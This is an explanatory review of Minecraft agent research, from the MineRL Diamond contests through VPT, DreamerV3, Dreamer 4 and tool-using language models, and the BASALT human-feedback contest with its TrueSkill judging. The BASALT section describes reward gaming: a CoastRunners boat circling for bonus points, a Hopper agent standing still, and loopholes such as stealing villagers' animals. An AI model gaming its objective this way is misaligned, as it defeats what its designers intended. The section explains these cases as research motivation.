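The agent received extra rewards for each needed item until it had enough, whereas the contest rewards only the first. These rewards and the use of a separate agent for each item made little difference to the average score, although one agent got as far as a furnace and a stone pickaxe. Adding fixed sequences of crafting commands then raised the average more than sevenfold, and in at least one episode the agent made an iron pickaxe. It still had to find trees, stone and iron ore by itself, which it had learned to do from reward alone.

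The CraftRL team used PPO to train a tree-chopping policy without recordings of human play, then added hand-written crafting sequences. A controller pre-trained on the recordings switched between the policy and the sequences. This agent scored 23.81 in the contest, about three times as much as the two pure RL entries that year.

Neither result completely isolates the effect of crafting. The scripts in the controlled test replaced some of the learned sub-policies, so the agent had less to learn, and CraftRL's controller used human data. But a 29-point gain from scripted commands alone strongly supports the organisers' first reason.

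### The 2021 intro track

The organisers had come to think the rules of the research track put off newcomers. In the new intro track, teams could write behaviour by hand, train for as long as they liked on any hardware, and see the actions and the inventory in readable form. They submitted only the finished agent, which the organisers tested in 100 unseen worlds. Teams still could not modify the game.

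Scores were much higher than in 2020. WinOrGoHome won with 645.55, followed by X3 with 442.38 and zhongguodui with 349.97. The tenth-placed team scored 38.42, almost as much as the 2020 winner.

WinOrGoHome trained one network with PPO, without dividing the task into stages. The agent made a decision every four frames and saw the images from its last four decision points together, which let it perceive movement. It also received the number of each item in its inventory and the number it had collected since the start of the episode. Without the second number, an agent that had turned all its logs into planks would have no record of having found them.

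The team built its knowledge of Minecraft into the agent in three ways. It designed a list of 20 actions, and it masked some of them when, by its understanding of the game, they made no sense. Masking sets an action's probability to zero and redistributes that probability among the remaining actions. If all 20 actions are equally likely and ten are masked, each of the others rises from 5 to 10 per cent, so the agent wastes fewer attempts on commands that cannot work. The team also wrote a more detailed reward to guide the agent through the items that depend on one another.

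The agent then practised for 2.5 billion frames, about 310 times the sample budget of the research track. That is nearly four years of continuous play at normal speed. A single copy of the game running as fast as possible would take 96 days to generate that many frames.

The 21 diamonds account for 215 of the agent's 645.55 points. The remaining 430 come from earlier items, which are worth at most 547 points per episode, so the agent made an iron pickaxe in between 55 and 79 per cent of episodes and got a diamond in roughly a third of those. The score is 64 per cent of the average in the human recordings.

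X3, the team that also won the research track, wrote nearly the whole agent by hand. A behaviour tree, which is a fixed set of rules for choosing the next step, controlled every stage except tree-chopping. Its actions included attacking until the inventory changed or time ran out, levelling the camera, and clearing all the ore near the agent. Simple colour detection helped the agent recognise certain blocks and avoid deadly ones. X3 used SQIL to train the tree-chopping stage from human recordings.

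Kanervisto and colleagues write that the agent made an iron pickaxe in 70 per cent of runs and found a diamond in 10 per cent. Those rates alone would give about 485 points, more than its official score of 442.38, so they are either rounded or come from other runs.

X3's division of labour fits the organisers' view of what is easy to program. A single if-then rule can craft an item once the materials are there, but it is hard to write rules for spotting a tree and walking up to it. In the NetHack Challenge, another contest on a long and varied game, scripted agents had beaten learned ones by a wide margin. In the intro track, by contrast, the learned agent obtained diamonds at about twice X3's rate.

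### How much the low scores count against pure RL

WinOrGoHome's result shows that an agent can learn the diamond task from reward alone, which the earlier scores had left in doubt. The team's choice of methods suggests that reinforcement learning depended on how much practice was allowed. It used imitation alone in the research track, where practice was scarce, and reinforcement learning in the intro track, where agents could practice more.

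It is less clear how much of the improvement came from practice and how much from the team's knowledge of the game. WinOrGoHome changed the actions, the reward and the number of frames at the same time, and nobody published results for its agent trained for only eight million frames, or trained with the raw keys and menus for 2.5 billion. The test of scripted crafting shows that knowledge of the game can help a great deal. But the average score in that test was still only 33.5, far below WinOrGoHome's, so it seems likely that the long training was necessary too.

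The 2020 examples deserve the least weight. Preferred Networks offered them as starting points for contestants. It considered the default settings of PDDDQN adequate, although it noticed that a ten-step target improved the method significantly. Elytra's modified Rainbow scored about 20 times as much in 2019 as the Rainbow example did a year later. The hidden action codes and the missing inventory must explain part of that gap, but the gap also shows that a single lightly tuned version of a method is weak evidence of how well the method can do. The examples with demonstrations were weak for similar reasons. SEIHAI, which also used SQIL, scored 13 times as much as the SQIL example.

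The two 2019 entries are better evidence, because their teams had adapted the methods to the task and reduced the number of actions. They still rarely got past the wooden tools, while mc_rl's clone scored five times as much without any trial and error. Under the eight-million-frame limit, learning from demonstrations worked far better than these teams' trial and error.

Agents still needed human knowledge after the limit was lifted. WinOrGoHome's agent learned without demonstrations, but people had chosen its 20 actions, decided when each made sense and written a reward to guide it from item to item. Agents outside the contests later also obtained diamonds through reinforcement learning alone, but no agent in the contests did so using only the original actions and rewards.

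## 2022 to 2026: diamonds outside the competition's limits

The intro-track diamonds of 2021 came from an agent with hand-picked actions and 2.5 billion frames of practice. Agents have since obtained diamonds by imitating online videos and then practising, by practising inside a learned model of the game, and by training only on recordings. In 2026 general-purpose language models also obtained diamonds using ready-made tools. None of these efforts kept to the competition's limits, and each changed the task differently, so their success rates should be interpreted with caution.

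### VPT: imitating online videos

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent at OpenAI to play with a mouse and keyboard, as a person does. The agent doesn't have the contest's crafting menus, so it has to open the crafting window and drag each item into place with the cursor. It sees only a 128-by-128-pixel image of the screen.

Online videos do not record which keys the player pressed. The researchers therefore paid contractors to play while a program logged their keys and mouse, and used 1,962 hours of this play to train a network that infers each action from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the network uses later frames too. If the view swings left, for example, the player must have moved the mouse left. The network identified 90.6 per cent of key presses correctly on unseen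 recordings. The researchers then used it to label about 70,000 hours of video, filtered from 270,000. Their later tests suggest that 100 hours of logged play, costing about $2,000, would have worked nearly as well.

Next they trained a behavioural clone with 0.5 billion weights on the labelled videos, which took nine days on 720 graphics processors. It learned to chop trees and make planks, but it made an average of only 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Further training on about 3,000 hours of video from the start of new games multiplied the number of tables by 2.5 but added no new skills. Training instead on 420 hours of contractors building houses multiplied the number by 213, and the clone began to make wooden and stone tools, which was as far as cloning alone got.

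For the last step, reinforcement learning, Baker and colleagues gave the agent ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds. They rewarded each item up to the quantity a player would need, so the second and third logs counted too. The agent practised for 14 billion frames according to the main text and 16.8 billion according to the appendix. Even the lower figure is 1,750 times the contest budget. The outcome depended heavily on where practice started:

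| Starting point | Penalty for drifting from it | Furthest the agent got |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | None | Occasional sticks from broken leaves, no reliable supply of logs |
| Clone of all the videos | Yes | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Clone tuned on new-game videos | No | Crafting tables |
| Clone tuned on new-game videos | Yes | Diamond pickaxes |

The penalty has the same form as the one in CLEAR, which i4DS used in 2019, but it compares the agent with a frozen copy of the clone from before practice began, not with the older policy that played a stored step. This helps preserve skills the agent has not yet had a chance to use. The clone had trained on videos of people smelting iron, although it never got that far. If hours of chopping trees weaken this skill in the agent, the frozen copy still has it, and the penalty pulls the agent back towards it when the agent first stands at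 a furnace with iron ore. The penalty's weight starts at 0.2 and shrinks by 0.05 per cent after each of about 4,000 rounds of updates, to roughly 0.03, so the reward gradually has more influence on the policy.

Without the penalty, progress stopped after 100,000 episodes, even though the researchers tried five learning rates for that version. They ran each version only once, but the gap between crafting tables and diamond pickaxes is too wide to be explained by luck.

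The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent of episodes, mined a diamond in almost 20 per cent and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent. The contractors, with the same goal, did so in 57, 15 and 12 per cent. The agent was at least as good as the contractors at reaching diamonds, but worse at collecting enough of them and making the pickaxe.

Baker and colleagues compare this with earlier agents that obtained diamonds in about 0.1 per cent of episodes. They leave out WinOrGoHome, whose agent had mined 21 diamonds in 100 episodes the year before. Under the contest's scoring, VPT's rates would earn about 640 points, close to WinOrGoHome's 645.55. VPT did it in ten minutes instead of 15 and with much harder controls, but it used at least five times as much practice, in addition to the videos.

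### DreamerV3: practice in a learned model of the game

Much of the difficulty in learning from random weights lay in the controls, including the need to hold the attack key long enough to get a log. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) made the controls easier and obtained diamonds with no human data. *Nature* published a version in 2025.

The DreamerV3 agent learns a world model, a network that predicts what the game will do next. The world model compresses each observation into a short code and keeps a running memory of what has happened. It uses this memory and the agent's next action to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. It learns by comparing its predictions with stored play.

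The agent's policy then practises on predictions. It starts from a moment in the stored play and chooses an action, and the model supplies the next code and reward. This continues for 15 steps, or three quarters of a second of game time, without the game running. Since hardly any rewards fall within so short a stretch, a critic estimates what would follow. The policy moves in this direction:

$$\frac{R_t - v(s_t)}{\max(1, S)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

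$R_t$ combines the imagined rewards with the critic's estimate of the rewards that follow them, and $v(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction before the action, so the numerator is an advantage, as in other policy-gradient methods. $S$ measures how widely recent returns have varied, leaving out the top and bottom 5 per cent. If $S$ is 4, an advantage of 2 is scaled down to 0.5. When rewards are so rare that $S$ falls below 1, the formula divides by 1 to avoid magnifying noise. A small bonus for varied actions keeps the agent exploring. The discount factor is 0.997, so a reward 1,000 frames away keeps about 5 per cent of its value.

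DreamerV3 trains on each real frame about 32 times. If each pass starts a new imagined sequence, the policy is trained on about 480 imagined steps for every step in the game.

Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents for 100 million frames each, which is 58 days of continuous play and 12.5 times the competition's limit. Training each agent took 8.9 days on a single graphics processor. The team used the same settings as in more than 150 other tasks. Hafner told Scientific American that testing the method on the diamond task had been an afterthought.

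All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond during training, but each had at least 2,777 episodes in which to do so. By the end of training, they were finding diamonds in only 0.4 per cent of episodes. None of the three older methods in the comparison found any. With one point per item, DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 out of 12, IMPALA 7.1, Rainbow 6.3 and PPO 5.1.

DreamerV3 kept the contest's crafting menus and its twelve items, but Hafner and colleagues changed several other things:

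- They shortened the time the agent has to hold the attack key to break a block, and kept the jump key pressed for 200 milliseconds at a time.
- They put the actions into a single list, so that the agent makes one choice per frame.
- They gave it 30 minutes per episode instead of 15.
- They showed it its health and hunger, and the highest number of each item it had held so far.
- They let the episode continue after the agent broke diamond ore. The original software stopped it at once, sometimes before the agent had picked up the diamond.

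The first change helps most at the start, when an agent without demonstrations is most likely to fail. The last change suggests that the software may also have kept some contest agents from getting a diamond they had earned.

The paper's abstract calls DreamerV3 the first algorithm to collect diamonds without human data or a curriculum (a planned sequence of easier tasks). WinOrGoHome's PPO agent had already done so. A caption in the same paper states the claim better, adding that earlier approaches needed human data or game-specific rules. WinOrGoHome wrote such rules into its agent's actions and rewards. That agent found diamonds about 50 times as often as DreamerV3, after 25 times as much training.

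Hafner and colleagues also contrast their single processor with VPT's 720. This comparison overstates the difference somewhat, because the VPT agent that mined diamonds was built from a model half the size of the largest one and trained for half as long. But the agent's practice alone took another six days on 80 graphics processors and 56,719 ordinary ones, so DreamerV3 used far less computation by any measure.

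### Dreamer 4: diamonds from recordings alone

DreamerV3 had to play the game to learn how it works. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, introduced Dreamer 4, an agent that learned without playing the game. It learned only from 2,541 hours of play by OpenAI's contractors, about three times as much as the MineRL recordings. Like VPT, it uses the mouse and keyboard.

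Training had three stages. First, a model with two billion weights learned to predict video frames from the previous 9.6 seconds of play and the player's actions. Then the same network learned to predict the players' actions and the rewards for 20 subtasks, such as mining a log or placing a furnace, which made it a behavioural clone with a built-in simulator. Finally, reinforcement learning trained its policy inside the simulator, with a penalty for departing from the clone's behaviour. The updates used only whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, not by how much, so that subtasks with larger returns would not dominate.

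Dreamer 4's simulator has to be accurate, or the agent will learn things that don't work in the real game. As a test, a person tried 16 tasks in it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft simulator. But the simulator still has a short memory, and the items in its inventory sometimes blur or change.

Hafner and colleagues tested the agents in the real game for 1,000 hour-long episodes. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item. The VPT agent is the clone tuned on videos of newly started games, without reinforcement learning.

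| Item | VPT clone | Ordinary clone of the contractors | Dreamer 4 before practice in the simulator | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 95.7 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Stick | 52.6 | 95.0 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 93.5 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 86.5 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 83.9 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
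| Furnace | 0.0 | 16.2 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Most of the improvement over an ordinary clone came from learning to predict video, before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning in the simulator then helped mainly with the late items. Diamonds rose from none to seven, and episodes with an iron pickaxe rose from 169 to 290. The increase in iron pickaxes is stronger evidence that this training worked, because the difference in diamonds is small. Dreamer 4's success rates would earn about 256 points on the contest's scale, more than three times the best research-track score, but its episodes were four times as long. It took 20.7 minutes on average to find a diamond in the episodes where it found one, so most of its diamonds would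 have come too late for the contest.

During the tests, a fixed list of 25 instructions also set the order of the agent's subtasks, beginning with ten logs and ending with diamonds. An ordinary clone without such guidance made a stone pickaxe in 8.8 per cent of episodes, while one with it did so in 53.8 per cent.

Dreamer 4 used about 28 times less data than VPT, which trained on the 70,000 hours of video that passed the filter. Hafner and colleagues write that it used 100 times less, but they count all 270,000 hours that OpenAI collected. Dreamer 4 beat only the VPT clone. With reinforcement learning in the real game, VPT obtained diamonds almost 30 times as often as Dreamer 4, in episodes a sixth as long. The clone in the table was also not the best toolmaker among VPT's clones, since the one tuned on house-building had made wooden and stone tools.

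The two papers disagree about how to use the contractors' recordings. Baker and colleagues concluded that the recordings were far more useful for labelling videos than for direct cloning. Their direct clones, trained on up to 1,000 hours of general play, made no crafting tables. Hafner and colleagues' direct clone, without any list of instructions, made a table in 63.8 per cent of episodes, far more often than the VPT clone. They used newer methods and trained it only on stretches of play in which someone completed one of the 20 subtasks. OpenAI had also asked its contractors for more purposeful play later in the project, including attempts at a diamond pickaxe. A modest amount of relevant play is probably more useful for this task than a huge amount of general play, although nobody has tested the effect of the data separately from that of the newer methods.

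### Language models as players

Language models learn how to get a diamond in Minecraft from the text they are trained on, before they play. They play by writing short programs that call tools such as "mine this kind of block". Ordinary code inside the tool then finds the block, walks to it and digs it up. The models therefore avoid nearly all the difficulties that held back the contest agents, which had to control the camera, hold down keys and issue rare crafting commands. Often they don't have to search for ore either, because the tools can read the game's data about blocks hidden underground.

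In *EviCraft*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this last advantage matters. They gave six language models the same tools in the same ten worlds, with an hour of game time per run. In one condition, the tools could use information only about blocks that the agent had seen or touched. In the other, they could also use information about hidden blocks nearby, as standard tools do. Three mid-sized models obtained a diamond in 32 to 40 per cent of runs in the first condition and 76 to 94 per cent in the second. The strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, obtained one in 72 per cent of runs without hidden information, so it did no better than much weaker models that had it.

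Further tests with one mid-sized model, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, show where the difference comes from.

| What the agent could use | Runs with a diamond |
|---|---|
| Blocks in a 110-degree view ahead | 10% |
| Visible blocks in every direction | 32% |
| The same, with two hours instead of one | 46% |
| Visible blocks for the model, hidden ones too for its tools | 80% |
| Visible and hidden blocks, with the range and memory of normal sight | 86% |
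| All blocks in the surrounding area | 90% |

Almost all of the gain comes from access to information about blocks hidden in rock, and the tools account for most of it even when the model itself receives no such information. In the fourth condition, 737 of the 851 calls to dig a tunnel returned a target's coordinates before the agent had broken any blocks.

Diamonds can be found without this information. Yi and colleagues had people search with the same tools and the same limited knowledge, starting from the point where only the diamond was missing. The people succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts, and DeepSeek's model in 11. The remaining problem is therefore deciding where to look underground, on which the contest agents had also lost much time. The 10 per cent in the first row is the fairest figure to compare with agents that see only the screen, but even there the tools recognise every block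 perfectly, and the game pauses while the model computes its next action.

In *ROCKET-1* (2025), by contrast, vision-language models mark objects on the screen and a learned policy then controls the mouse and keyboard. The language model GPT-4o plans the steps, according to The Decoder's *ROCKET-1 mines diamonds in Minecraft by seeing and tracking objects*.

Researchers have also moved on to harder goals. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) uses getting a diamond as the shorter of two test tasks. The longer one adds 14 milestones and ends with killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports that four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon killed the dragon after 27 hours and 2,783 programs. They controlled their players through Mineflayer, a programming library whose search function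 finds hidden blocks, so the result is little evidence of how well they could have searched by sight.

### The diamond task at the end of 2026

Set side by side, the results show how much each approach relaxed the contest's conditions. The last column covers the three mid-sized language models.

| | 2021 research track | VPT with practice | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 | Language models, visible blocks only |
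|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human data | About 830 hours of recordings | 70,000 hours of video, 1,962 hours of logged play | None | 2,541 hours of recordings | General training data |
| Frames of practice | 8 million | 14 to 17 billion | 100 million | None | None |
| Computers for training | 1 graphics processor, 4 days | Up to 720 for 9 days, then 80 for 6 days | 1 for 9 days | 256 to 1,024 of Google's AI chips | No training for the task |
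| Controls | Coded actions | Mouse and keyboard | Keys and crafting menus | Mouse and keyboard | Programs and tools |
| Changes to the game | New textures | Play continues after death | Faster digging, easier jumping | None reported | Play continues after death, pauses for thinking |
| Minutes per episode | 15 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Episodes with a diamond | 0% | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 32 to 40% |

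An agent can now obtain diamonds fairly often if it has enough practice or good enough tools, but doing so reliably from the screen alone is still difficult. VPT remains the best after four years among the agents in this section that play with a mouse and keyboard and have a published success rate.

No agent is known to have obtained a diamond under the original research-track rules. Dreamer 4 stayed within the frame budget by not practising at all, but it used other recordings, far more computing power and a hand-written list of steps. DreamerV3 came closest to meeting the hardware limits, but it used 12.5 times the permitted practice and an easier version of the game. Baker and colleagues credit two earlier methods, ForgER and Align-RUDDER, with diamonds in 0.1 per cent of episodes, but both relied on simplified actions and neither obtained its diamonds in a contest. The organisers last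 ran the research track in 2021, and nobody has since had an agent retrained under its rules.

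## 2021: BASALT, four tasks with no reward function

The Diamond organisers could score agents automatically because a program can check whether a player has an iron pickaxe. Most things people want done are harder to check. Nobody knows how to write a formula that determines whether a summary includes an article's most important points, or whether a new house suits its village. In 2021 a partly new group of organisers, led by Rohin Shah, started BASALT (the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks), a sister contest with tasks of this kind.

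Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) explain in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* why they wanted to avoid a reward function. An agent can usually find a way to score well on a hand-written reward function that its designers did not intend. Their example is an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling forever to collect power-ups for bonus points, without ever finishing the race. The game's designers had meant the points as a rough guide to good racing, but reinforcement learning treats a reward as the complete definition of what the agent should do.

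Shah and colleagues prefer to treat a reward as one piece of evidence, which may be wrong or incomplete, about what people want. Other evidence includes demonstrations, comparisons between two attempts, and corrections. They call training on any of these learning from human feedback, a term that includes imitation learning. They hoped that better methods would also be useful outside games. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace without realising that she then couldn't pay the rent. A human assistant would probably point this out first, but nobody could list in advance every situation in which an assistant should hesitate. The organisers also suggest that lawmakers could require companies to train a system to match people's idea of "fair" or "safe", without anyone defining the word mathematically. They acknowledge that this would not settle whose idea to use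 when people disagree.

### The case against older tests

Researchers usually tested these methods on games that already had a score. They trained the agent on demonstrations or comparisons, without showing it the score, and then measured how many points it got. Shah and colleagues object that the game itself may reveal the goal. In many Atari games, an agent that plays badly gets stuck or dies, so almost any incentive to keep playing leads to a good score. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, rewarding them only for reaching situations they had failed to predict. Many of the agents still did surprisingly well by the game's own score.

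An example from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is more extreme. Some imitation methods train a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability $D(s,a)$ that a step came from the expert and not from the agent. The agent then receives this reward:

$$r(s,a) = -\log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big)$$

If the discriminator learns nothing and always outputs 0.5, every step gives a reward of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. This reward contains no information about the expert, but the total grows the longer the robot stays upright. Shah and colleagues report that an agent trained with this constant reward scored 1,000 points in Hopper, about a third of an expert's score. Shah writes in his *Alignment Newsletter* that the agent had learned to stand still.

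The formula causes this problem because it never gives a negative reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) says it works well in environments that need a survival bonus, and shows how to remove the bias. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) found that, without such a correction, always-positive rewards did much better than others in environments where episodes vary in length. It concludes that the agents there learned largely from the bias rather than from the expert's behaviour. A high score in such an environment is therefore weak evidence that an imitation method works. This objection applies little to ObtainDiamond, however, because an agent there earns nothing by staying alive.

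Shah's other objection does apply to the diamond task. Researchers who know the true reward can use it to choose their settings, which they could not do for a task without one. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) is a later example. For each combination of settings, the researchers tested the agent at ten points during training and kept the best average reward over ten attempts. They then searched for the settings with the highest score. The agents learned from demonstrations alone, but the researchers used the reward to select them. The Diamond team mc_rl had done something similar in its later tests.

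Minecraft suited the organisers because players pursue many different goals in it. In Pong an agent either hits the ball back or loses the point, so it can learn little about what people want. In Minecraft an agent could reasonably build, farm, explore or fight, and the game doesn't favour any of these. Shah adds that people who know the game well are easy to hire, and that researchers could train agents on the many Minecraft videos on YouTube, as OpenAI did a year later with VPT. He hoped that agents would eventually join public servers and help players with their projects.

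### The four tasks

Each task consists of a short description in English, a type of landscape and some supplies. Every agent carries a snowball, which it throws to end its attempt. MineRL's documentation for a later version of the tasks lists time limits of 3 minutes for the cave, 5 each for the waterfall and the animal pen, and 12 for the house.

**FindCave.** The agent starts on a plain and has to search for a cave, then end the episode once it is inside. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the official wording. The organisers meant it to be the easiest task. A program with full access to the game could check for rock above the agent's head, but an agent standing under a cliff or in a hole it had dug might pass the test. The later version forbids digging down from the surface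 to find a cave. A programmer could add more conditions like this, but would have to think of each loophole before the agent found it.

**MakeWaterfall.** The agent starts in the mountains with two buckets of water, a stone pickaxe, a stone shovel and 20 blocks of cobblestone. In AIcrowd's *MakeWaterfall*, it has to build a beautiful waterfall, then move to a good position and take a scenic picture of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the agent takes the picture by facing the waterfall and throwing the snowball. One bucket is enough for a large waterfall. A program can easily detect that the agent has emptied it, but judging whether the waterfall is beautiful and the view scenic is hard. A reward for the amount of water in the picture, for example, would favour an agent that stood extremely close to the water.

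**CreateVillageAnimalPen.** The agent starts in a village on a plain, with 64 fence posts, 64 gates, and carrots, seeds and wheat for luring animals. It must build a pen next to one of the houses and get two animals of the same kind into it. Only chickens, cows, pigs and sheep are allowed. Much of this is easy to count, but AIcrowd's *CreateVillageAnimalPen* also tells the agent not to harm the village, and lists taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers as examples of harm. A program that only counted the animals inside a fence would reward an agent for stealing them from the villagers, which may well be the quickest way to get two. A ban on all changes to the village would not work either, because the agent may need to reshape the ground around a house to make room for the pen.

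**BuildVillageHouse** was meant to be the hardest task. According to AIcrowd's *BuildVillageHouse*, the agent has to build a new house in the style of the village and in a suitable place, such as beside the path, without harming the village. It must then give a tour, turning slowly to show all the walls and the roof. It has a stone pickaxe, a stone axe and various building blocks. The type of village varies, so the agent has to look at the existing houses to know what to build. In the later version, the agent carries 28 kinds of material, from oak logs to packed ice, many of which would look out of place in any one village. A program that scored the house against the game's own house plans would mark down a new design even if it fitted the village perfectly.

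### What teams could use

According to AIcrowd's contest page, teams would get 40 to 80 human demonstrations of each task. Some run longer than an agent's time limit, and Goecks and colleagues note that not all complete the task. The total for the four tasks, 160 to 320, is similar to the 211 recordings of ObtainDiamond, but the Diamond teams also had many recordings of simpler tasks.

The organisers also supplied a behavioural clone as a starting point. It saw only the screen and had no memory. In the waterfall task it learned to walk up to waterfalls but usually did not make one, probably because players spend only a tiny fraction of their time emptying a bucket. Without a memory, an agent also cannot tell whether it made the waterfall in front of it. The contest page suggests giving the agent a memory, having people compare its attempts, or having them point out when it should have placed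 the water.

Teams could use any kind of human feedback that a hired Minecraft player could give after at most 30 minutes of training. Teams that wanted feedback while an agent was learning had to write an interface and a guide of no more than ten pages, so that the organisers could repeat the agent's training with their own people. The four agents together could use up to four days of computing and ten hours of live feedback. The organisers' first draft had suggested five hours of feedback for each task, or 20 hours in total.

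BASALT allowed hand-written code, which the Diamond research track had prohibited. A team could script any behaviour, write its own reward function or label extra images. Shah and colleagues reasoned that a company building a real system would use whatever worked. They prohibited teams from taking information from inside the Minecraft program beyond what the contest supplied, even during training. For example, a team could not get the distance to the nearest tree from the game's internal data, because no such data exists in the real world. The organisers also barred pretrained models that had not been public before the contest began. The next contest, described in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023), was about fine-tuning large pretrained models.

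Several readers questioned this freedom in the comments on *BASALT*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. One thought the contest would be more interesting if designers did not know the tasks in advance. Shah replied that people who build real systems do know what the systems are for. He also saw the freedom as a test of the organisers' main claim, that it is hard to write a reward function for these tasks. If they were right, allowing teams to write one should not help them much. Teams would have to calculate the reward from the screen image and the inventory, since they could not read the game's internal state.

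A reader answered that a large enough effort could probably produce a waterfall without any machine learning. Shah was less confident about scripted behaviour than about rewards. The organisers had already dropped a couple of candidate tasks because they seemed too easy to script or to write a reward for. He predicted that scripts would not be enough for the remaining four unless a team put a great deal of work into them. He was only partly right, as the 2021 winner, KAIROS, scripted much of its agent but still relied on networks trained on human data to recognise its surroundings and move around.

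### How people's choices became ratings

The organisers ran the submitted agents in new worlds and recorded videos. In a preliminary phase, participants and website visitors compared the videos, but only paid raters with no stake in the result decided the final ranking. These raters first read the task description and saw examples of better and worse attempts. For each comparison, the organisers showed a rater videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world, and the rater decided which agent had done it better.

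The organisers turned these choices into ratings with TrueSkill, which Microsoft had developed to match players on its Xbox Live gaming service. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel present it in *TrueSkill* as a generalisation of the Elo system used in chess. TrueSkill describes each agent's skill with a bell curve. The mean $\mu$ is the best estimate, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ measures the uncertainty, which shrinks as results come in.

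TrueSkill assumes that an agent's performance varies from match to match around its true skill, with standard deviation $\beta$. The agent that performs better on the day wins. If there are no draws, the probability that agent A beats agent B is:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. It is 0.5 at 0, 0.84 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. The term $2\beta^2$ reflects the luck of both agents in a single match, and the other two terms reflect the uncertainty about their skills. According to the documentation of the TrueSkill software package, new players usually start with $\mu = 25$ and $\sigma = 8.33$, and $\beta$ is usually 4.17.

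After the contest, Goecks and colleagues, who made up team KAIROS, ran a similar evaluation that included recordings of people. In FindCave they rated the behavioural clone at 24.32 with an uncertainty of 1.27, and the people at 32.90 with an uncertainty of 1.52. With the usual $\beta$, the probability that a rater prefers the human recording is:

$$\Phi\left(\frac{32.90 - 24.32}{\sqrt{2 \times 4.17^2 + 1.52^2 + 1.27^2}}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{8.58}{6.22}\right) \approx 0.92$$

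So people should win about 11 in 12 comparisons. The clone can win occasionally, for instance if it starts beside a cave and the person does not.

TrueSkill estimates the ratings from match results. If two new agents meet, the winner's rating rises from 25 to 29.4 and the loser's falls to 20.6, while the uncertainty of both drops from 8.33 to 7.17. A surprising result moves the ratings further than an expected one. The organisers planned to choose the matches that would be most informative about the ranking. They calculated separate ratings for each task, since an agent may be good at one and poor at another.

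Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, report that a reasonably stable ranking took thousands of comparisons. By then the uncertainty of a typical rating was about 0.7. If the errors of two ratings are independent, the uncertainty of the difference between them is about 1, so two agents need to be roughly 2 points apart for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance. An agent 2 points ahead wins 63 per cent of comparisons, so the judging could not reliably detect an advantage much smaller than that.

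To combine the four tasks, the organisers first planned to subtract the average rating of all the agents on a task, $m$, and divide by the standard deviation between agents, $s$. This would have stopped a task with widely spread ratings from deciding the contest. But if all the agents did about equally well on a task, $s$ would be tiny, and dividing by it would turn meaningless differences into large ones. They therefore never divided by less than 1:

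$$\text{task score} = \frac{x - m}{\max(s, 1)}$$

Suppose $s$ is 0.2 and an agent's rating $x$ is 0.3 above average, well within the uncertainty of 0.7. The original formula gives a score of 1.5, while the revised one gives 0.3. An agent's final score was the average over the four tasks, so a task that every agent failed in much the same way hardly affected the ranking.

Finally, the organisers read the top teams' training code and retrained their agents. In the Diamond contests the retrained agents decided the final scores, but in BASALT retraining was only a check against cheating. A team would have lost its place if its retrained agents had behaved very differently from the ones it submitted, but this did not happen. Shah admitted on LessWrong that a team could still have used forbidden information to choose its settings and written only the chosen values into its code. He thought this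 would not be worth the trouble.

### What human judging cost

Shah and colleagues estimated in the proposal that hiring people to judge the agents would cost about $100 per submission, so they planned to use paid raters only at the end. Until then, teams had to rely on a public leaderboard. The proposal required every team that submitted again to spend an hour or two comparing other teams' agents, and the contest page offered a $500 lottery to anyone who helped. The leaderboard still received too few comparisons to be reliable, and the final ranking was completely different. The organisers had allowed two weeks for the final judging but finished only about a week before the December workshop, and they later recommended allowing three months.

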